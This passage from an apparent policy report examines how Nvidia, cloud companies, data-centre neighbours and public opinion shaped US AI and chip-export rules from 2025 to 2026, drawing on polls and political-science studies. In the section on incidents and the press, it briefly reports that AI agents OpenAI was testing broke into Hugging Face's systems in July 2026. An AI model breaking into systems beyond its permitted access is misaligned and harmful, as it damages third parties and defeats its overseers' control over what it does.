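In April 2025, the government began to require licenses for the H20 too. RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. The government reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met with Trump. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

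Huang also wanted to sell better chips. He argued that keeping American companies out of China would help Chinese chipmakers grow. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is far more capable than the H20. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, and it now judged each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the main conditions:

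- Exports could not reduce the chip supply available to American customers.
- Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The government charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

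Nvidia at one point also sought permission to sell chips from its newer Blackwell generation, but the administration never agreed, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had advised Trump against Blackwell sales on security grounds. The administration approved H200 sales over Anthropic's objections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

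#### How few chips arrived

US permission to export chips led to few sales at first. In February 2026, Nvidia had a license for a small number of H200s but no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. None had received any, and buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

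Some chips did arrive later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, including the H200, so it doesn't show how many H200s were sold. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and had no plans for more, but it didn't explain why.

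Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and it reportedly worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through the United States. Beijing's restrictions are the main reason so few H200s reached China, so sales figures are a poor measure of Nvidia's influence in Washington. American officials may have expected Beijing to block many of the chips. If so, approving the sales was a way to please Nvidia without giving China much computing power.

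#### Did Nvidia change Trump's mind?

Huang lobbied for months before the decision, and the official explanation for it resembled his argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, said controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Trump and Huang are also close. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), when Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

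But the decision also followed a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, so Trump may have meant it as a concession to China. China's reluctance to accept the chips somewhat weakens this explanation, because a concession the other side doesn't want is of little use in a negotiation. Perhaps China wanted Blackwell chips instead, or valued the easing of controls in principle.

Officials could have reached Huang's view on their own. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes months of internal debate over whether the bans were pushing Chinese companies to develop rival chips. Huawei's progress was public knowledge. The H200 policy was a compromise between a full ban and what Nvidia wanted, and its tariff gave the Trump administration a share of the proceeds, much like the earlier H20 deal.

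Nvidia most likely made it easier for Trump to approve H200 sales, a decision that already appealed to him. Its failure to get Blackwell sales approved shows a limit to its influence, since Huang had the same access to the President in both cases. A good test of this account would be whether officials had considered H200 sales before Huang proposed them, but the public record doesn't settle this.

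### Nvidia in Congress

The evidence of Nvidia's influence is stronger for the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the bill in 2025 to give American customers the chance to buy advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon supported it. Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. The dispute was as much among compute providers as between compute providers and developers.

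Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got the measure removed from the annual defense bill. Nvidia's opponents included two of the world's richest companies, so money alone is a poor explanation for its win. The result fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that allies in government predict lobbying success better than resources do. It is unclear whether White House opposition would have been enough to remove the measure without Nvidia's lobbying.

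Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his bill. That is close to Nvidia's entire federal lobbying budget for 2025, so he was probably counting money spent on other issues too. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang wrote that America should always have access to the most advanced chips first, which was the principle behind the bill his company had fought. When Banks pointed out the contradiction, Huang said he didn't know the bill's details.

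#### The 2026 defense bill

Nvidia has had less success on export rules this year. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three export measures in the final defense bill, according to Eastland, who cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. The bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act, also sponsored by Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which would affect equipment companies such as ASML more than Nvidia.

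Nvidia's standing suffered in November after revelations about chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman under federal investigation for possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Huang denies giving her confidential information. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, he faced hostile questions from both parties. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

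But the scandal can't explain all of the change, because Congress was already turning against chip sales months before Huang's troubles became public. A House committee had approved a version of AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), and Banks got it into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The scandal may still have mattered at the last stage, because the House's defense bill had no comparable limits and negotiators could have left the Senate's limits out of the final bill, as they did with GAIN.

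The loss may also hurt Nvidia less than it seems to. Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the bill would mainly stop him or Nvidia from changing that policy for 18 months. The original bill would have let Congress block individual export licenses within 30 days of receiving notice. That would have threatened H200 sales more directly, if Nvidia ever resumes them.

The tracking requirement shows why officials should be careful with a company's claims about how hard a rule would be to follow. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install Nvidia software that can show government auditors where chips are. The law might demand more than this software can do, but Nvidia evidently decided that some form of tracking was practical once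 Congress was about to require it.

Huang admitted to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. A researcher who inferred political weights from the written export limit alone would therefore underestimate how much the policy favored Nvidia.

### The limit on renting chips abroad

In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department finally acted against chip rental in overseas data centres. Its interim rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures cited by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that frontier developers use.

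Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the new rule the largest expansion of advanced-computing controls under Trump. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at the scale the rule covers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which protects some ordinary business for companies such as online retailers.

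Security officials seem to have prevailed over the department that normally writes these rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. It also doubts that existing law authorizes the whole rule, since the department had previously asked Congress for this power. A bill to grant it passed the House but has not become law, so a company could challenge the rule in court.

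Officials released the rule days after Huang's resignation. They couldn't have written such a long and technical rule in that time, so his departure could at most have affected when they released it.

Estimates of the rule's cost to Nvidia differ widely. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, while Nvidia's finance chief said it would have no effect on total revenue. Both could be roughly right if Jefferies' figure describes sales to the affected data centres, since Nvidia has a backlog of other customers who would take the same chips. In that case, Nvidia has much less at stake in Chinese demand than its sales there suggest, at least while chips are scarce.

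The rule favours American cloud companies over their foreign competitors. It adds a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to American companies if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian rival could. American companies may have lobbied for this exemption, or officials may have trusted them more. American companies still need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

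The table summarizes who wanted what in the main disputes over chips.

| Decision | Wanted looser limits | Wanted stricter limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft | Anthropic | Government chose not to enforce it |
| Blackwell sales to China | Nvidia | Anthropic, senior security officials | No permission |
| H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Nvidia | Anthropic | Permission with conditions, but few deliveries |
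| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia, White House | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft | Left out of the defense bill |
| Chip tracking, 2026 | Nvidia and other chip companies had doubted it | Members of Congress from both parties | In the final defense bill, not yet law |
| Rule on renting chips abroad, 2026 | Unclear | Treasury, National Security Council | In force |

### Checking cloud customers

Governments could also use compute providers to watch for dangerous AI development, because few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of banks, which must by law check their customers and watch for illegal payments because the government can't inspect every transaction.

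A cloud company already knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. From this and basic technical data, it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or just running one, and estimate how many computing operations the training took. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a customer unknown to regulators runs 50,000 chips together for three months. The cloud company could report that the customer had probably passed the threshold, even if the customer told nobody.

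A compute provider could not tell whether a customer had tested a model for danger without access to the customer's code and data, or new methods of proving facts about a model without revealing the rest of it. A company that trains models in its own data centres, as Google does, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues say the reporting duties should cover such companies too, but self-reporting is a weaker check than reports from an outside supplier.

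In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024).

Industry objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the proposal had "a number of fatal flaws". ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive.

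Privacy campaigners also objected. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) pointed out that cloud companies would have to check their American customers too, to find out which customers were foreign. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, CDT also argued that existing law forbids handing over some of this information without a subpoena.

The department seems never to have finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still describes it as proposed. When Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, he removed the basis for the reports on model training. But the identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation can't fully explain why they stalled too. Cloud companies got what they wanted, but the change of president and the privacy objections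 might have been enough to stop the rule without the companies' opposition.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips brought back some customer checks for a different purpose, mainly to identify Chinese customers. Chip exporters must now keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns and controls their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that refuses to provide this information may be unable to buy chips. An American or French developer could still train a dangerous model without triggering these checks.

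### Data centres and their neighbors

Compute providers face direct opposition from the public over data centres. Residents near a site are the kind of group that Olson expected to organize easily. They worry about their water supply, noise and home values, and they can pressure a local council that needs their votes.

In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project linked to Amazon after residents protested about its use of water and power. Two months later, Microsoft dropped plans for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition. These are fairly strong cases of public influence, since the protests came first and the companies plainly wanted to build. But the Tucson developer pursued the project outside the city limits, and Microsoft said it would look for another site in the region. Local opposition can keep a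 data centre out of a town without reducing the total computing power that companies build.

The most widely cited count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It found that opponents had helped to block or delay 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, about two-thirds of those it was tracking. That share applies only to sites where people are protesting, and most sites may attract little protest. The count also combines delays with refusals, although a company can usually tolerate a delay of a few months. Some of the delayed projects might have had to wait for a grid connection anyway.

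Opponents of data centres have found it harder to win statewide restrictions. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it didn't exempt a project planned for a former paper mill. Legislators in New York proposed a pause of at least three years. A state government has to consider construction jobs and tax revenue across the state, while a town council can refuse a project and let another town have the jobs.

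Texas has been one of the most welcoming states for data centres, but a 2025 law required new large power users to accept cuts to their supply during grid emergencies, and in 2026 the state paused grid approvals, with exemptions for some projects. The exemptions make it hard to say whether the pause is a defeat for compute providers, because companies with exempt projects gain if their competitors have to wait, while companies that were about to apply lose.

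#### Who pays for the power

Electricity customers are harder to organize than a data centre's neighbours because each household pays only a small share of the cost of new power lines. But state regulators and official consumer advocates can act for them, and have sometimes succeeded.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers if a company reserves a large supply and then leaves. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had backed a more lenient proposal. Very large companies can therefore lose before a state commission, although in this case the utility also opposed them and wanted a guarantee that it would recover its costs.

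The Ratepayer Protection Act also addresses whether households should help pay for the power that data centres need. Technology companies have promised the White House that they will cover these costs themselves. Power is a small part of the cost of a data centre full of expensive chips, and a late grid connection can cost more than a high electricity bill, so companies may accept higher charges in return for faster permits. A law would still bind companies that didn't make the promise or later regretted it.

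### Where compute providers win, and what it means for safety

Compute providers have won most clearly when they wanted to block a rule and the White House supported them, as when Nvidia stopped the GAIN AI Act. They have lost more often when security officials or local residents had a strong interest of their own and the power to act on it. Nvidia had a political success when it won permission to sell H200 chips to China, but the Chinese government took away most of the permission's value.

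Most of these rules affect frontier AI safety only indirectly. Limits on chip exports could slow Chinese developers, which might reduce military risks and let American companies be more careful. But these limits don't require anyone to test a model, and an American developer with more chips could use them to move faster. Towns that refuse data centres mainly change where companies build, unless so many refuse that companies run out of good sites.

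The proposed cloud reports would have had a more direct effect, because they would have warned the government about some powerful models during training. The November rule also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Weights are the numbers a developer produces in training, and anyone with enough chips can use them to run the model. The US government now has stricter limits on renting chips to Chinese companies but no longer has this specific control on sending them a finished model.

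## How far public opinion moves AI rules

Residents have stopped a few data centres by protesting to their town councils, but people who worry about the AI models themselves have no similar local body to appeal to. They can vote, write to officials or support a group that campaigns for them. Polls show fairly clearly that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but it is much harder to show that public opinion has changed any rule.

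### What Americans tell pollsters

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 65% of Americans think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, while 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% chose "too little". The center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026.

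*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If both polls are right, at least 32% of Americans want more regulation but doubt the government will do it well.

The table shows how the answers differed by party, in percent. Both pollsters counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

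| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little on AI, 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65 | 77 | 53 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 62 | 54 | 70 |
| The same, 2026 | 67 | 74 | 61 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, 2024 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| The same, 2026 | 59 | 65 | 53 |

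Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained some. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that time, so the question probably measured trust in the President as well as opinions about AI. The 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government has done too little may also partly reflect trust in the President.

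These polls measure salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes, less well. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but someone can call AI regulation urgent and still vote based on the price of groceries. Pollsters could measure salience better by asking people to rank AI against other issues, or by asking whether a candidate's position on AI would change their vote.

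The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the largest share for any issue. Voters who expect the same from both candidates on an issue can't use it to choose between them. Still, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on AI, so most people seem to have answered out of party loyalty.

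### How the question changes the answer

People support regulation less decisively when a question makes them choose between two things they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States, and asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". Support was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

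The researchers also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and asked which one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or about 56% to 44%.

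The majority who favor safety is much smaller than the majority who agree that AI needs regulation, but one question was about what regulation should aim for and the other about whether to regulate at all. The 12-point gap may understate the preference for safety. When both proposals in a pair put safety first, one still had to lose, which moves both percentages toward 50%. Neither question mentioned a trade-off, such as a six-month wait for a better medical model, so the survey doesn't show how much people would give up for safety.

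Answers about who should be in charge are just as sensitive to wording. In a Fox News poll that let people assign responsibility for AI to more than one institution, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said the federal government should, and 39% said state governments should. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between proposals, Americans preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies. A developer and a safety group could each cite one of these results as evidence of public support.

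Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, but a stronger preference for government over company authority. The difference would matter if governments listened mainly to the well-off, as some political scientists believe they do.

### Does policy follow opinion?

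The best-known evidence that governments listen mainly to the well-off is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether Americans favored a particular change in national policy, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whom they treated as the economic elite. They also measured whether interest groups favored or opposed each change.

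Middle-income support predicted policy fairly well when Gilens and Page considered it alone, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a larger number means a stronger link between a group's support and a policy's adoption). When they added high-income people and interest groups to the same calculation, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for high-income people and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get the policies they want only when the elite wants them too.

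#### The replies

Bashir (2015) objected that Gilens and Page's method can't reliably separate the influence of two groups that want nearly the same things. The correlation between middle-income and high-income support was 0.94, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Gilens and Page's correction for survey errors lowered it only to 0.78. The inverse method has the same difficulty separating developers from compute providers when every rule splits its burden between them in the same proportions.

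To see how serious this was, Bashir generated artificial data in which middle-income people had slightly more than half as much influence as the rich, then applied Gilens and Page's method. In more than 20% of trials, the method estimated middle-income influence at essentially zero. The method can therefore miss a lot of influence, but this test doesn't show that it did so in Gilens and Page's study. Bashir calculated that a true coefficient of 0.03 was about two and a half times as likely as one of 0.41 to produce the published result.

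A simpler approach is to look only at the policies on which the rich and the middle class disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 89.6% of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%). These numbers are hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens generally lose when they disagree with the elite.

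But 67 of the middle's 87 wins came when it opposed a change and the change didn't happen. Most proposed changes fail anyway, so some of those wins were probably luck. The rich did better at getting new policies. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favored and the middle opposed, but only 26% of those that the middle favored and the rich opposed. This comparison is more relevant to AI, because people who want stricter rules are asking for a change.

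Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, examines cases where the middle class and the rich support a policy to different degrees. He argues that policy still ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the rich, because the policies most popular with one group are usually the most popular with the other. This argument is about preference attainment, and middle-income people might still be getting what they want only because they happen to agree with the rich, as Gilens and Page claimed. But if Enns is right, that lack of influence makes little difference to the policies they get.

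#### What is left of the finding

Taking the replies into account, the rich have a moderate advantage in getting policies changed, and the influence of middle-income people is very uncertain. The replies weaken the result for interest groups less. The coefficient for these groups was 0.59 alone and 0.56 in the combined calculation. Business groups as a whole seemed to matter much more than mass-membership groups such as trade unions, but Bashir points out that this was largely because the data included more business groups. Individual groups of either kind had about the same influence.

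Everyone in this debate agrees that policy is slow to change. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favored a change, the government made it 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of the rich favored it. The preferences of income groups and interest groups together explained about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so whether a policy passes must depend largely on other factors, such as which party controls Congress or whether a bill can get through the Senate.

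### Comparing opinion with AI rules

Federal policy doesn't match what most people want on the main question in the polls. Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred government authority, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the White House accord relies on companies' promises. California and New York did adopt safety laws, and the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Those decisions are closer to what most people say they want.

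The polls are less clear about preemption. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% of Americans want the federal government, rather than the states, to lead on AI regulation. But this doesn't show that they support preemption, because someone who wants Congress to lead may still want to keep California's law until Congress acts, or even afterward if the federal law is weaker.

California's law matches public opinion, but that doesn't show that the public influenced the legislature. The bill had a determined author and Anthropic's endorsement, so it might have passed even if voters had been indifferent. The Republican governors who opposed the federal ban on enforcing state laws were defending their own powers, so they too might have acted without public pressure. Evidence of public influence could include a legislator who changed her vote after seeing a poll of her district, or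 legislators in close races supporting stricter rules than colleagues of the same party in safe seats.

A mismatch between public opinion and the rules doesn't show that the public had no influence either. In the worked example, the public would most like a safety rule of s = 1.2, but a government that gives industry 1.25 times the public's weight chooses s = 0.2, a sixth of that. The public still accounts for all of the 0.2, because the rule only costs the industries money and a government that ignored the public would have adopted no rule. Similarly, public worry may have helped stop Congress from overriding state laws, even though it hasn't persuaded Congress to pass a strict law of its own.

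### How opinion could reach lawmakers

#### Elections and state legislatures

Models of probabilistic voting imply that a candidate gains nothing by backing a safety rule that 65% of voters like if that changes nobody's vote. The November 2026 results can't show how many votes AI changed, because most candidates backed by the AI super PACs were likely to win anyway.

Opinion may have had more effect on what candidates promised. Micah Lasher, who beat Alex Bores in Manhattan, also campaigned on AI safety, and Byron Donalds endorsed state AI rules in Florida even though Leading the Future had backed him. Both men may have been following voters, but they may also have believed what they said. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks either party could benefit by persuading voters that it has the right approach to AI. A candidate who agrees with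 him has a reason to support regulation even before an election confirms his view.

Public opinion has more chances to affect AI rules in state legislatures, because a bill that fails in one state can pass in another. But only 39% of voters in the Fox News poll wanted states to have a great deal of responsibility for AI. States have probably led on safety laws because bills could pass there, not because the public wanted states to make the rules.

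#### Ballot measures

Some states, including California, let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. A ballot measure can affect policy even if nobody votes on it. In 2018, a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, paid for a data privacy measure that qualified for the California ballot. Legislators preferred a law they could amend more easily, so they quickly passed a privacy law of their own, and he withdrew the measure.

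A safety group could use the same threat of a ballot initiative against a legislature that was about to weaken an AI bill, but not in New York or at the federal level, where there is no initiative process. Collecting signatures across a large state also costs millions of dollars, so whoever pays usually decides what voters get to vote on. Even a poll showing strong support for an AI measure would not reliably predict the vote, because developers could spend months advertising the measure's drawbacks.

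#### Incidents and the press

News of an accident can make people care more about a risk they already disliked. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Lundgren and Tallberg note that attitudes toward regulating nuclear energy have been very sensitive to prominent events, and expect opinions about AI to change as people experience its effects.

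However, most of the public concern about AI came before the Hugging Face attack in July. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in the last full week of June and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The government also halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June. News coverage of the attack can't have caused that rise in concern or the halt.

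The fact that the White House accord came after the attack doesn't show that press coverage led to it. Officials could have reacted to the attack itself, which they would have heard about without newspapers, and leading developers were already calling for some kind of coordination. To isolate the effect of coverage, a researcher could ask the same poll question before and after an incident, then check whether legislators from the places where opinion moved most were also the most likely to change position.

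### Public comments on proposed rules

A federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final rule, so members of the public can address regulators directly. The draft also gives researchers an unusually good starting point for judging whether comments changed the rule, because it shows what officials intended before they read them.

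*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews agencies' rules. Across more than 1,500 rules, a rule was more likely to change during review when only business groups lobbied on it, but not when only public interest groups did.

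Both studies measure changes to a draft, which may make public interest groups look weaker than they are. Suppose a consumer group persuades an agency to propose a strict rule. The group already has what it wants, so its comment asks for no changes, while companies ask for many. If the agency makes a few small concessions, the companies appear to have had all the influence, because neither study would count what the group achieved before the draft.

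Agencies also make some kinds of changes more readily than others. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Counting successful comments would therefore overstate how much commenters changed what the rules require.

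#### The evidence in comments on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the worry that, on AI, companies flood regulators with technical information nobody else can match. They gathered comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies, used an AI model to find every source each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length from different kinds of commenters.

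| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 |
| Business | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, and most of those sources were websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Organizations of all kinds cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and 13 of the 38 were civil society organizations.

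This is good evidence that companies don't dominate the supply of published research to regulators, at least in public comments, but it doesn't show that they lack influence. A company can describe its own costs or test results without citing anything, and an agency may find one such number more useful than ten articles. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether citations changed any rules, because many of the proposals and requests never led to a rule.

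The study also leaves out most of the individuals who commented. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because such comments rarely contain substantial evidence. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments. The decision makes sense for a study of evidence, but the 2,664 comments left after further exclusions are a poor sample of public opinion.

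Public comments have had little chance to affect the main frontier AI rules. State legislatures wrote the safety laws that bind developers, and legislatures don't have to respond to comments. The Commerce Department issued its limit on renting chips abroad as an interim rule, which an agency can put into effect before it considers comments.

### Who speaks for the public?

Many short comments come from organized campaigns. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both say AI systems trained on their work threaten their livelihoods. Someone else chose the topic and wrote most of the text, though the senders may well have agreed with all of it.

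*Public Pressure*, a study of organized comment campaigns, found that most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump. The study attributes this to the political leanings of the groups that organized the comments, and found that these groups focused on a small share of policies. An agency that counted comments would therefore learn much more about which groups organize well than about what most people think.

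Advocacy groups can still be important. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when historians credit an interest group with a major policy change, it is often an advocacy group that claims to represent the public, even though businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. Historians may notice public campaigns more easily than private lobbying, so this finding may overstate advocacy groups' influence. Bashir notes that in Gilens's earlier research, mass-membership groups were largely why social welfare policy followed the wishes of poorer Americans more closely than other policies did.

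A group funded by a few donors has a weaker claim to represent the public than one that depends on millions of members. Olson's theory explains why donor-funded groups exist, because one wealthy donor can pay for a campaign that the public would never organize. The public benefits if the donor wants the same things it does. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, a group represents the public only if the amount it is willing to spend on a rule rises and falls with the public's gains, and it is the donor's lobby if its spending follows the donor's gains instead.

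Public First is a difficult case because most Americans agree with it that AI needs more regulation, but Anthropic has funded an associated nonprofit and might benefit from some of the rules the network supports. One way to judge the network's independence is to see what it does when a rule would help the public but hurt Anthropic. The same test applies to Leading the Future and its donors. Leading the Future is also further from majority opinion, since only 8% of Americans think the government has done too much to regulate AI.

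Groups that agree with the public about regulation may still have different priorities. In Pew Research Center's survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of workers were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, and that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. A campaign to prevent catastrophes might win a law that addresses none of these concerns. Most people might still support the law, but the campaign's donors would have chosen which public concern the government dealt with first.

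Governments or companies could also ask people directly. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, reports an experiment that tried this. Each of the 746 participants helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent interview and then speak for them, and by giving their opinions to a single AI system that made the decision. They rated the agents as fairer than the single system, but most preferred to take part themselves.

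In a separate test, AI agents representing simulated people held thousands of discussions. An agent got a result closer to what its person wanted if that person told it to write longer messages or cooperate less, so people who knew how to instruct an agent would have more influence than people who didn't. A developer that ran such a process to advise on real rules would also choose the questions, which would give it some control over the agenda.

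## Where the models' assumptions fail for AI

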